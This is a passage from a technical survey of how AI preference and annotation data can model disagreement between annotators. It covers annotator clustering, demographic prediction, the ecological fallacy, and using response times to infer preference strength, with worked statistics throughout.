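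Clustering annotators who tend to agree gives the model more examples of each point of view than it would have of each person. Some people contribute far fewer labels than others. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts, one of the 11 annotators supplied 46% of the labels and another only 4%. The clusters also don't have to follow demographic categories. But annotators can agree for reasons other than a shared outlook. For example, those who secretly used similar chatbots could end up in their own cluster.

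Belay and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. On the Pidgin posts, the best clustered model had a macro-F1 (the average of the scores for each label, out of 100) of 71.8, compared with 50.0 for the best model of individual annotators and 23.5 for a model trained on majority votes. These results are less impressive because the majority-vote model probably failed to learn anything. About 55% of the Pidgin posts were negative, and labelling every post negative would score about 23.7. The same seems to have happened on posts in Mozambican Portuguese, where 66% were neutral and the majority-vote model scored 26.5, exactly what it would get by labelling every post neutral.

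The test also combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and compared the result with the original majority label. It therefore measures how well clusters help a model recover the majority's answer, not whether the model can predict a minority cluster's judgments.

### Values written in words

In 2025 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed value profiles, which are plain-language descriptions of the values that seem to guide someone's ratings, such as a preference for frank answers or a dislike of being lectured. A model can use a profile to predict the person's other ratings. The annotator can also read the profile and object if it is wrong, which is hardly possible with an embedding. Wang and colleagues list this work among studies that found limited or negative effects from using demographics.

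Inferring the profile from ratings avoids relying on what people say they value, which proved a weak guide in PRISM. But a profile based on a few ratings could be badly wrong and still read like a convincing description of someone.

### Simulating groups without opinion data

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to predict a population's answers to survey questions without training on anyone's opinions. Their method runs when someone asks the question, which is why they call it inference-time modelling. It has five steps:

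1. A language model chooses which attributes matter for the question. Age and gender always count, and it can add education, religion and ethnicity.
2. The system lists every combination of these attributes and estimates its share of the country by multiplying published figures. If 20% of people are over 65 and 30% have a degree, it puts older graduates at 6%. The true figure may be lower if fewer people went to university when they were young. A language model removes combinations it considers implausible.
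3. For each remaining group, a language model invents a typical person and then several different perspectives that people in the group might have.
4. Another language model estimates how someone with each perspective would answer.
5. The system averages the estimates within each group and then across groups.

The researchers compared the results with real answers to 2,088 questions across 131 countries, using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of proportions match. Depending on the language model, the method reduced this distance by 13% to 25% relative to an earlier system that combined models trained on text from different communities.

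Generating several perspectives per group was especially important. In one comparison, using only one raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.31 for whole countries and from 0.27 to 0.38 for demographic subgroups. A model of a population therefore has to include disagreement within groups as well as between them.

Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population. Larger groups tended to have larger errors, so equal weights probably helped by limiting the influence of the worst estimates. Population weights would give the right total if the estimates for each group were accurate, so this result is not a reason to ignore them.

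In a harder test of simulated people, Xu and colleagues told four language models to adopt an annotator's demographic profile and rate the text, then compared the results with individual ratings. On three datasets, the best model was more accurate than always predicting the average rating. It was less accurate on politeness and on doctor–patient conversations, with errors of 0.93 and 1.02 points, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for the average.

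### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from the average of their group. Orlikowski and colleagues give the example of research in which white annotators were more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic. It doesn't follow that any particular white annotator would do so.

The researchers tested whether demographics improve predictions for individuals when a model already has some of each person's labels. They compared three models on a sample of the US toxicity dataset. The first had an output layer for each annotator. The second added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group. The third had the same extra layers but assigned people to groups at random, to check whether any improvement came only from making the model larger.

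| Annotators | No group layer | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

The scores are macro-F1, out of 100. None of the differences was statistically significant, nor were those for age, education or sexual orientation, and random groups scored as well as real ones.

One explanation is that a person's earlier labels already contain most of what their demographics would reveal. If older people rate comments more strictly, a strict older annotator's labels already show that strictness. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about new annotators, for whom the model may have only demographics. It also used one attribute at a time and a broad definition of toxicity. Group membership may matter more for comments about the group itself.

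In a 2025 follow-up, Orlikowski and others gave a language model written profiles of the annotators and fine-tuned it on their labels. According to Xu and colleagues, the fine-tuned model predicted ratings better than a text-only one, but did not benefit from the demographics. Both findings can be true if a detailed profile identifies an individual annotator. Suppose only one annotator is a 43-year-old Catholic man with a doctorate. If he rates strictly, the model can learn to associate his profile with strict ratings without learning anything about how Catholics or men rate in general.

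This could also explain part of the improvement that Fleisig and colleagues found. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers in their data belonged to more than one annotator. Their model did worse when they added an ID number, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because language models have trouble using a bare number. When Deng and colleagues put ID numbers in front of the sentiment texts, BERT's accuracy fell from 47% to 39%. The best way to separate demographics from identity is to test on people who supplied no training labels.

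Statistical analysis gives a similar result. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language using a regression with a separate baseline for each annotator, so that one very strict person's ratings would not be mistaken for an effect of age or gender. In two of the datasets, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. The method pushes small effects towards zero, so it may have missed some.

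Combinations of person and text mattered more. Hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. Women may rate texts with slurs about prostitution as more toxic. In a dataset spanning many countries, people who cared strongly about protecting the vulnerable gave different ratings, and this effect appeared in both halves of the sample. About half of the other effects did not reappear in the second half, even though the two halves had similar demographics and rated the same texts.

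### Baseline, shift and residual

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why demographics seem to help in some studies and not in others. They divide a judgment into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = c(x_i) + \delta(x_i, z_j) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if annotator $j$ calls text $i$ offensive and 0 otherwise. The baseline $c(x_i)$ is the share of a broad population that would call the text offensive. The shift $\delta(x_i, z_j)$ is how far above or below that baseline the share is among people with the annotator's demographic profile, $z_j$. The residual $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else, including personal values and passing moods, and averages zero among people with the same profile.

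Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, and 35% of the first group and 25% of the second find a comment offensive. The baseline is the overall rate, 0.30, and the group shifts are +0.05 and −0.05. If someone in the first group finds the comment offensive, their judgment is 1 and the residual is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Knowing a person's group doesn't change the yes-or-no prediction, because "not offensive" is the best guess for everyone.

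Averaging makes the shift easier to detect. Write $p_j$ for the baseline plus the shift, $\hat{y}_j$ for the model's prediction, and a bar for the average over $n$ people. The actual average is $\bar{y} = \bar{p} + \bar{\varepsilon}$, so the model's error is $(\bar{\hat{y}} - \bar{p}) - \bar{\varepsilon}$. If the residuals are independent of the predictions and average zero, the cross term disappears when we square this and take the expected value:

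$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{\hat{y}} - \bar{y})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{\hat{y}} - \bar{p})^2\big] + \operatorname{Var}(\bar{\varepsilon})$$

A better model can reduce only the first term. If the residuals are also independent of one another, each with variance $\sigma^2$, then the variance of their sum is $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{\varepsilon}) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

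In the example, a model that uses the baseline but not the groups has an error of 0.05, or 0.0025 when squared. Averaging over more members of one group reduces the residual variance but doesn't change this error.

| Group members averaged | Squared error from ignoring the shift | Residual variance | Share of error due to the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.208 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.021 | 11% |
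| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 55% |

A model that learned the shift perfectly would barely improve its predictions for individuals, but would more than halve its error for the average of 100 people.

Averaging removes only variation that is independent across people. If a recruitment platform attracts people with a particular outlook that no demographic question records, recruiting more people from it won't remove the resulting bias. The shifts also cancel in a balanced sample of the whole population, as in the example, where they are +0.05 for half the people and −0.05 for the other half. Knowing the shifts therefore improves a population estimate only if the sample is unbalanced, or if reasoning about groups somehow gives the model a better baseline.

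### What the decomposition shows in real data

Wang and colleagues applied these ideas to DICES and two other sets of offensiveness ratings. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same text, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Overall agreement was 63% to 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Combinations of attributes could explain more.

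The researchers then compared three ways of asking a language model for a judgment. In the first, the model received only the text. In the second, it also received the annotator's profile. In the third, it received both, and before answering it had to write out whether people like the annotator would read the text differently. All three versions estimated the share of people who would find the text offensive, then predicted yes or no for the annotator. The two versions with profiles also predicted whether the annotator's group would find the text more offensive than others did, less offensive, or about the same.

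The researchers prompted nine language models in this way. They also trained four of the nine, first on worked examples and then with rewards for correct predictions.

| Level and measure | Models | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, balanced accuracy (higher is better) | Prompted | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| | Trained | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
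| Groups, squared error (lower is better) | Prompted | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| | Trained | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Population, squared error (lower is better) | Prompted | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| | Trained | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Demographics made almost no difference to predictions for individuals, and slightly reduced the accuracy of trained models. But they lowered population-level error from 0.191 to 0.128 for prompted models and from 0.120 to 0.075 for trained ones. The researchers conclude that demographics do help predict judgments, but that variation between individuals hides this.

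That conclusion may be too generous, because the text-only model has a built-in disadvantage at the population level. It receives no information about the annotators, so it gives essentially the same yes-or-no answer for all of them. If 30% of people find a text offensive and the model answers "no" for everyone, its squared error is 0.09. A model that answers "yes" for a fifth of the profiles has an error of 0.01, even if every one of those "yes" answers is wrong. Shuffling the profiles, as Orlikowski and colleagues did with their groups, would show how much of the improvement comes from demographic information and how much from varying the answers.

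The models' direct estimates of the population's opinion avoid this problem because they can be any proportion. When prompted models received only the text, these estimates had a squared error of 0.065, about half the 0.128 from simulating every annotator and averaging. A developer who only wants to know how many people would find something offensive is therefore better off asking the model directly.

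Profiles also improved the direct estimates, which is odd because the population's opinion doesn't depend on which annotator's profile the model is given. With profiles and reasoning, the error fell from 0.065 to 0.050. The profiles seem to make the model account for differences between people. Without them, it predicted that 37% of the texts would offend fewer than 10% of people, but only 17% of the texts did. Reasoning about profiles lowered the predicted share to 26%. Averaging many slightly different estimates probably helped too, since the improvement was smaller before averaging.

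BERT, a much simpler model, did even better. Trained on individual labels and given only the text, it estimated the population's opinion with an error of 0.029. Two ways of adding demographics gave errors of 0.030 and 0.028. When enough people have judged similar texts, keeping every label may matter far more than knowing who gave it.

The language models' predicted shifts are the best evidence that they had learned something about groups. The version with explicit reasoning was better than the other two at identifying which groups generally find texts more offensive. In one example, a model correctly predicted that a Japanese annotator would object to a text on a historically sensitive topic, even though Japanese annotators called fewer texts offensive overall. But predictions of how a group would react to a specific text were at best four percentage points better than chance. In one test,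 replacing the model's shifts with shifts from unrelated texts sometimes improved its final answers.

### People who differ from their group

A model that uses only demographics makes the same prediction for everyone with the same profile. Suppose people are evenly split on whether a text is offensive, and one attribute with two equal groups explains 6.2% of the variation, the highest figure Wang and colleagues found. About 62% of one group and 38% of the other would then call the text offensive. A model that predicts "offensive" for everyone in the first group would be wrong for about 38% of them.

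It is accurate to say that a member of the first group has a 62% chance of objecting, but converting that prediction to "yes" for every member makes the group look unanimous. If a developer fills in missing votes this way, the dataset will lose the opinions of the other 38%. Drawing each missing vote at random from the predicted probabilities would keep the right proportions, but it would still assign people opinions they may not hold.

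Explicit reasoning can make stereotypes easier to spot without removing them. In their prompt, Wang and colleagues instruct the model to "never infer an opinion from an identity". One of their models correctly reasoned that a Canadian might be sensitive to a post attacking Canadians, but it also suggested that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence.

A rating history gives people a way out of the stereotype. Imagine a woman whose demographic group calls 60% of a set of comments toxic, while she called only 2 of her first 20 toxic. A common approach, partial pooling, combines the two sources. If the model treats the group average as equivalent to 10 of her own ratings, its estimate of how often she will call a comment toxic is

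$$\frac{20 \times 0.10 + 10 \times 0.60}{20 + 10} \approx 0.27$$

The estimate would have been 0.60 before she had rated anything, and would be about 0.15 after 100 ratings at the same rate. Demographics provide a starting point, and her own judgments gradually replace it. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which partial pooling best balanced fitting each annotator with generalising to new data.

Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group "as a monolith" and argue that predictions cannot replace recruiting its members. They suggest using their model to find texts on which a group's views are uncertain or divided, then asking more people from that group about those texts. Xu and colleagues raise a similar concern about groups defined by several attributes at once, since a model has few examples of them and may reduce them to a caricature.

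### From ratings to choices between responses

None of these studies tests whether demographics help to predict which of two AI responses someone prefers. The models can be adapted by giving each annotator their own reward function. Suppose annotator $j$ scores response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r_j(x, y) = r(x, y) + b_j + d_j(x, y)$$

where $r$ is the average score, $b_j$ is how generous the annotator is in general, and $d_j$ is their particular reaction to this response. In a Bradley–Terry model, the chance that they choose A over B depends on

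$$r_j(x, A) - r_j(x, B) = r(x, A) - r(x, B) + d_j(x, A) - d_j(x, B)$$

The generosity term $b_j$ cancels. Someone who gives every response 20 points less than other people do makes the same choices as they would.

An annotator's general strictness is probably the easiest trait to learn from a few ratings, but it doesn't help predict which of two responses they will prefer. Neither does a group's average strictness. Pairwise predictions depend on how a particular person reacts to a particular response, which Wang's models predicted least well from demographics.

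One result from Deng and colleagues fits this account. In their humour dataset, each annotator picked the funnier text in about 133 pairs, more than three times as many items as each annotator labelled in the sentiment dataset. Yet adding an embedding for each person raised BERT's accuracy only from 54% to 58%, and adding the summary of their past labels removed the improvement. Past labels that are mostly "first text" or "second text" reveal little about someone's sense of humour.

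A rating history could be much more informative if the model also received the text of the responses. Someone who has repeatedly chosen the shorter answer will probably do so again, and no demographic question would reveal that. Demographics may help more on prompts about religion, family or politics.

Community Alignment would allow a direct test of how well demographics and earlier choices predict a person's judgments, since it records demographics and contains many people's judgments on the same prompts. Researchers could compare predictions based on the responses alone with predictions that also use demographics, each person's earlier choices, or both. They would need to include people who supplied no training data, and to repeat the test with shuffled profiles.

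## Inferring the strength of a preference from response time

A choice between two responses shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. Two annotators might both choose the response that rejects physical discipline for pets, although one would be upset to receive the alternative and the other would hardly mind. A model that predicts both choices correctly still misses this difference. The difference matters when opinion is divided, because a majority with a slight preference could outvote a minority with a strong one.

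Knowing the strength of preferences also helps a reward model predict comparisons that nobody has labelled. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, and who therefore presumably prefers B to C. Strength also matters when outcomes are uncertain. To choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually better but occasionally disastrous, an AI system needs an estimate of how much better or worse each outcome is.

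Asking annotators how strong each preference is takes extra effort, and they may differ in what they call a "slight" or "clear" preference. Response time can be used instead, because people tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close.

### How the drift-diffusion model links choice and time

The drift-diffusion model is a standard psychological model of choices between two options. It treats a decision as evidence that builds up over time. The evidence starts at zero, and after time $\tau$ it has reached

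$$E(\tau) = v\tau + B(\tau)$$

Here $B(\tau)$ is random noise, and the drift $v$ is the difference in value between A and B for that person. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches a threshold $a$, and B if it reaches $-a$. A larger difference in value makes the evidence drift faster, and a higher threshold represents a more cautious person. The chance of choosing A and the mean decision time are

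$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}} \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

When $v$ is zero, the mean decision time is $a^2$. The observed response time also includes non-decision time, such as the time to see and understand the options. The table below leaves out non-decision time, sets $a$ to 1 and treats one unit of time as ten seconds.

| Preference for A | Difference in value ($v$) | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time |
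|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 10.0 seconds |
| Weak | 0.2 | 60% | 9.9 seconds |
| Strong | 2 | 98% | 4.8 seconds |
| Very strong | 4 | 99.97% | 2.5 seconds |

Choices are better than response times at distinguishing a weak preference from none, because response times are almost the same in both cases. A person with a strong or very strong preference almost always chooses the preferred option, so response times are better at distinguishing between those two strengths.

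Ignoring response times reduces the model to Bradley–Terry, in which the gap between the two scores is $2av$ and so combines strength of preference with caution. Someone with a threshold of 2 and a value difference of 1 would choose A 98% of the time, as would the person with the strong preference in the table, but would take 19 seconds on average instead of 4.8.

Times make it possible to separate the two. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, the average choice is $\tanh(av)$. Dividing it by the mean time gives

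$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{\tanh(av)}{(a/v)\tanh(av)} = \frac{v}{a}$$

Choices alone determine $av$, and this ratio determines $v/a$, so together they determine both $v$ and $a$.

A single response time is much less informative than an average. With the settings in the table, decision times have a standard deviation of 3.2 seconds for the strong preference and 8.0 seconds for the weak one. If someone makes one decision of each kind, the decision with the strong preference will be faster only about 73% of the time, even without distractions.

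### Methods based on the model

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds response times to preference-based bandits, in which a system chooses which pair of options to ask a person about next and tries to find their favourite within a fixed time. One example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every recommended product. Their choices are almost all the same, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one.

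Their method averages a person's choices and decision times over repeated answers to the same question, then divides one by the other as above. A linear regression predicts this ratio from the features of the options. To test the method, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets and simulated new answers. The system was consistently less likely to pick the wrong favourite when it used decision times. But the simulations assumed the drift-diffusion model, so the results show how much response times could help if the model is right. The researchers also warn that crowdworkers' attention varies, which could make their times unreliable.

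Annotators usually judge each pair in a preference dataset only once, so there is no average time to use. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore designed a method that does not need repeated answers. With $a = 1$, the average choice equals the value difference multiplied by the mean time. A simple approach would train one model to predict the mean time for each pair, $\hat{t}(x)$, and then find the value difference $r(x)$ that minimises $(Y - r(x)\hat{t}(x))^2$, where $Y$ is the choice. Any mistake in the predicted time would then distort the estimated preference. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction:

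$$\big(Y - (T - \hat{t}(x))\,\hat{r}_0(x) - r(x)\,\hat{t}(x)\big)^2$$

Here $T$ is the observed decision time, and $\hat{r}_0(x)$ is a rough estimate of the value difference, which can come from choices alone. Suppose the true difference is 2 and the predicted time is 20% too high. The simple method estimates the difference as $2/1.2$, or 1.67. If the rough estimate is 1.8, the corrected method gives 1.97. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the time prediction and the rough estimate, so it is small if both are modest.

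Under the model, the error in a linear reward function learned from choices alone grows exponentially as value differences increase, because the choices become nearly unanimous. With response times, the error grows only polynomially. In one simulation with a high threshold, the corrected method halved the squared error in the estimated rewards but reduced the value lost through wrong choices by only 18%. Response times therefore helped more with estimating how much better an option was than with identifying the better option. Sawarni and colleagues also used a large set of AI-generated images, but they used a scoring model in place of annotators and simulated the response times.

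Their method assumes that everyone has the same reward function, apart from differences that the input features capture. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, instead try to adapt to individuals. They give a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, a few of a new person's choices, and it predicts the next one without retraining. They prove that a simplified transformer can remain wrong about some people no matter how many choices it receives, and that adding response times removes this error.

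The proof that choices are insufficient applies to a network that uses a fixed linear rule to turn a person's average choices into a prediction. Ordinary logistic regression could recover the same person's preferences from enough varied choices, so the result does not mean that choices lack the necessary information, though response times may make fast adaptation easier. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, also use the drift-diffusion model, but to recover a population's average preference from anonymous annotators.

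### ResponseRank

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes only that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences within a suitable group of comparisons, such as those judged by one annotator. It therefore doesn't need a model of exactly how response time depends on preference strength.

| Choice | Response time | Example of a fitted strength |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ over $b_1$ | 1.2 seconds | 1.7 |
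| $a_2$ over $b_2$ | 1.7 seconds | 1.0 |
| $b_3$ over $a_3$ | 1.7 seconds | 0.9 |
| $b_4$ over $a_4$ | 2.3 seconds | 0.5 |
| Anchor | None | 0 (fixed) |

The method works as follows:

1. Group the comparisons by annotator, or by anything else that affects response time.
2. Write each comparison with the chosen response first. Its strength $s$ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one.
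3. Sort the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest.
4. Add an artificial item, the anchor, at the bottom of the ranking with a strength of zero.
5. Train the reward model to make this ranking likely.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking from the top. The chance that an item comes next is proportional to $e^s$ among the items that remain. For the four comparisons, the probability of the whole ranking is

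$$\prod_{k=1}^{4} \frac{e^{s_k}}{1 + \sum_{m=k}^{4} e^{s_m}}$$

where the 1 is the anchor's share, $e^0$. With the strengths in the table, this is 0.41 × 0.35 × 0.48 × 0.62, or about 4.3%. If the reward model assigned the same four strengths in reverse order, the probability would be only 0.65%. A Bradley–Terry model would give the four choices a probability of 27% either way, because it does not use their order.

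The reward model learns from the anchor which response the annotator preferred. If the model scores a rejected response above the chosen one, the comparison has a negative strength and belongs below the anchor, which makes the observed ranking less likely. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so a developer can include judgments with no recorded time. The example ranks the two choices that took 1.7 seconds one above the other, but in practice the method puts exact ties into separate rankings.

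On small synthetic datasets with five groups of comparisons, each with its own random speed, ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on all the data while using 61% to 83% of it. The benefit was smallest when the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times, where accuracy on the full dataset rose only from 76.3% to 77.7%. Ranking comparisons from all five groups together reduced accuracy to 69.9%, worse than ignoring time.

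### Tests with real annotators

The main language-model test in *ResponseRank* uses agreement between annotators instead of response time to measure the strength of a preference. MultiPref has four annotations for each pair, and the researchers ranked a preference as stronger when the four annotators agreed more. They trained reward models on one randomly selected choice per pair and evaluated them on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model gives higher scores to better responses.

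The appendices also report results using MultiPref's real response times. The researchers compared response times only between judgments by the same annotator on texts of similar length, and they limited rankings to two comparisons because short rankings are less sensitive to noise.

| Source of the strength ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
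| Response time | 47.2 |
| "Slight" or "clear" label from the annotator | 53.2 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |

Response times were no more useful than a random order, and both gave worse results than leaving strength out. Changing how finely the researchers grouped the texts by length made little difference. No method described here has yet used real annotators' response times to improve a reward model for chatbot responses.

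Agreement improved the score by three points and matched the baseline's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But it needed four annotations per pair, so matching the baseline still took about 2.8 times as many annotations. As with PreferRead, agreement is a poor substitute for an individual's certainty. If three people prefer one response and a fourth prefers the other, the fourth person's choice gets the same strength as everyone else's.

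Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's long annotation form hid any relationship between response time and preference strength. Annotators chose a response, rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, said how strong their preference was and gave reasons. The recorded time covers all of this, and someone with a strong opinion may write a longer explanation. Recording when the annotator first clicks on a preferred response, before showing any other questions, would give a cleaner measure.

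For a typical annotator, response time also had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text, but only −0.08 with agreement. The weak correlation with agreement is weak evidence against response time as a measure of individual preferences, because agreement describes the group. MultiPref's records would allow a more direct test, which is whether each annotator was faster on the pairs they called "clear" than on those they called "slight".

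### Why annotators take longer

The total time that annotator $j$ spends on item $i$ is roughly

$$T_{ij} = \frac{L_i}{s_j} + D_{ij} + O_{ij}$$

where $L_i$ is the number of words, $s_j$ is the annotator's reading speed, $D_{ij}$ is the decision time and $O_{ij}$ covers everything else, such as interruptions. For chatbot responses, reading can take far longer than deciding. The average item in PreferRead has 356 words, which take about 90 seconds at four words a second.

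Comparing two items judged by the same annotator gives a difference of

$$T_{1j} - T_{2j} = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{s_j} + (D_{1j} - D_{2j}) + (O_{1j} - O_{2j})$$

If the texts have the same length, reading time cancels out, whatever the person's reading speed. If the lengths differ, reading time can hide the effect of preference. At four words a second, reading 20 extra words takes 5 seconds, about the same as the difference between the weak and strong preferences in the earlier table. For someone who reads 2.5 words a second, perhaps because English is their second language, it takes 8 seconds. Small differences in length therefore distort a slow reader's ranking more, even without any comparison to faster readers.

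An annotator's habits cancel only if they stay the same across the items in a group.

| Influence on response time | Does comparing within one annotator remove it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reading speed | Yes, for texts of similar length | Group by length |
| Reading in a second language | General slowness, but not extra time on unfamiliar words | Also group by difficulty |
| Usual level of caution | Yes, if it stays the same | Compare within a session |
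| Phone or computer | Only if the person always uses the same device | Record the device and group by it |
| Text length or difficulty | No | Group similar texts together |
| Fatigue and practice | No | Vary the order and compare items judged close together |
| Interruptions | No | Record when the page is inactive |

Each extra grouping rule leaves fewer comparisons in a group. When Kaufmann and colleagues divided each annotator's MultiPref comparisons into eight groups by length, 14% of comparisons had nothing to be ranked against. With 32 groups, this rose to 42%. Grouping by device, session and difficulty as well would require many more judgments from each person.

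Length groups are also based on the assumption that people read everything, but some of PreferRead's annotators may have stopped early because they had already reached a firm opinion. Their reading less would then be partly a result of the preference itself, and correcting for it would remove useful information. An annotator may also have a very strong preference but a long response time if the decisive detail comes late, such as a serious error in the last paragraph. A record of each annotator's reading path could help researchers recognise both cases.

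Carelessness is a more serious problem because it can look like a strong preference. Suppose a bored annotator halves their usual threshold from 1 to 0.5. With a weak preference of 0.2, they will decide in 2.5 seconds on average and choose A 55% of the time. An annotator with the very strong preference in the earlier table also takes 2.5 seconds but chooses A almost every time, so the two differ over many choices, but a single fast click could come from carelessness or a strong preference.

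Comparing each annotator's response times only with their own stops a consistently careless annotator's preferences from all looking stronger than other people's. But if an annotator's attention varies, their most careless answers may be ranked as their strongest preferences. Repeating some items would help distinguish quick but stable choices from quick guesses. Developers should do this before using response time to measure strength, because they could otherwise give careless answers more influence.

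An annotator may answer slowly even when they care a great deal about the topic. For example, they may take a long time to choose between two responses about disciplining a pet because they care about both the animal's welfare and the owner's freedom to decide. In the drift-diffusion model, response time depends on the difference in value between the two responses. If both are good or both are bad, that difference can be small even when the topic is important to the annotator.

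### Comparing strength between people

Ranking only within each annotator also removes real differences between people. Someone who cares deeply about every item can produce the same order as someone who barely cares about any. ResponseRank might show that the pet item mattered more to an annotator than most of the other items they judged, but not whether it mattered more to them than to another annotator who made the same choice.

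Comparing preference strength between people requires stronger assumptions. The drift-diffusion formulas can estimate $v/a$ for each person, but comparing these ratios makes sense only if everyone has a similar threshold $a$. Estimating each person's threshold separately requires repeated or carefully chosen questions. Even then, the model measures value relative to the noise in each person's decisions, so a value difference of 2 may not represent the same satisfaction or disappointment for two people.

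## Using background and behaviour together in one model

Demographics help predict what an annotator will prefer, and behavioural traces help judge how reliable their answer is. A model that uses both could, in principle, represent a group's opinion without counting its members' careless answers. Nobody appears to have published such a model for choices between AI responses. The closest system predicts how many people will call a meme or video sexist.

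### The closest existing model

EXIST is an annual competition in detecting sexism on social media. According to the organisers' EXIST 2026 web page, *Why EXIST?*, 122 teams took part this year. In one form of the task, teams predicted the share of annotators who chose each label. They could use the annotators' demographics, along with recordings of gaze, heart rate and electrical activity in the brain (EEG) from people looking at the same material.

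Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026) combined annotators' background and behaviour in one system. For each meme, they calculated the share of its annotators in each category of gender, age, ethnicity, education and country. They averaged the sensor readings of everyone recorded viewing it, and marked missing readings so that the model would not treat them as true zeros. They also added descriptions of the meme's text and image that other AI models had produced. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, used these inputs to predict what share of annotators would call the meme sexist.

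On the development data, a version with demographics, sensor readings and text scored −0.66 on the competition's measure of how well predicted shares match real ones, where higher is better. Adding a numerical representation of the image raised the score to −0.49. The researchers then dropped the less useful features and added a language model's answers to three questions about stereotyping, objectification and misogyny, which gave the best score, −0.45. They never removed the demographics or the sensor readings, so the results don't show whether either helped.

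On the official test the system scored −0.46. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues, 2026) used neither demographics nor sensor readings and scored 0.23. Much of that gap probably comes from a stronger model of images and text, but the result shows that a team could do well without either kind of data.

The design also limits what such a system could learn. In *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes*, Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent (2026) recorded 16 people in their 20s and 30s, while six other annotators labelled each meme. Some memes had only two recorded viewers, whose average heart rate can't show whether one of the six annotators looked at the meme properly. Reducing demographics to shares also loses information, because the model's input doesn't record, for example, that the women called a meme sexist and the men did not. If every meme had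 the same mix of annotators, the shares would be useless because they would never vary.

It is unclear whether the sensor readings even help to predict the majority's label. Arcos and colleagues report that the readings raised the chance of ranking a random sexist meme above a random non-sexist one from about 77% to 79%. The largest improvement, 26% in the F1 score, was for a category with only 51 memes. Fasulo and colleagues tested 80 EEG measures and found that none separated sexist from non-sexist memes after correcting for the number of tests. However, their test covered 15,477 recordings, and Arcos and colleagues had collected EEG for only 7,714. If the rest were entered with placeholder values, the test would have understated any real difference. *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026) gives a more practical reason for leaving out the sensor data: the test set had 64 EEG measures that the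 training set lacked.

### Datasets with both kinds of information

Some datasets contain both demographics and behavioural traces for their annotators. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) describes a study of chatbot safety that gave 96 raters an optional demographic survey and recorded how long they spent annotating. DICES-350 has both kinds of data for each rater, but Aroyo and colleagues used the times to help decide whose ratings to keep and the demographics to analyse opinion. Researchers usually combine the two in this way, filtering first and modelling afterwards.

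PreferRead also has both background and behavioural data, although its creators analysed only the reading behaviour. One of them, Dongyeop Kang, had already studied demographics in *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023), which describes a model trained to predict how much annotators would disagree about a text. The model used the text and a short description of each annotator's age, ethnicity and gender. Overlapping research teams have therefore worked on the two parts of a joint model, but in separate papers.

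The term "behavioural" can make the literature seem more advanced than it is, because it can refer to nothing more than rating histories. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) groups 348 annotators by three "behavioral features", all drawn from their ratings: how often each person called a text sexist, how often they agreed with the majority and how varied their labels were. These features still show how much individuals differ, with one annotator calling 10.5% of texts sexist and another 93%.

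DICES-350 would be a good dataset for testing a joint model, because every rater judged the same 350 conversations. A useful test would compare predictions made with no annotator information, with demographics alone, with behavioural traces alone, and with both.

### A model built from published parts

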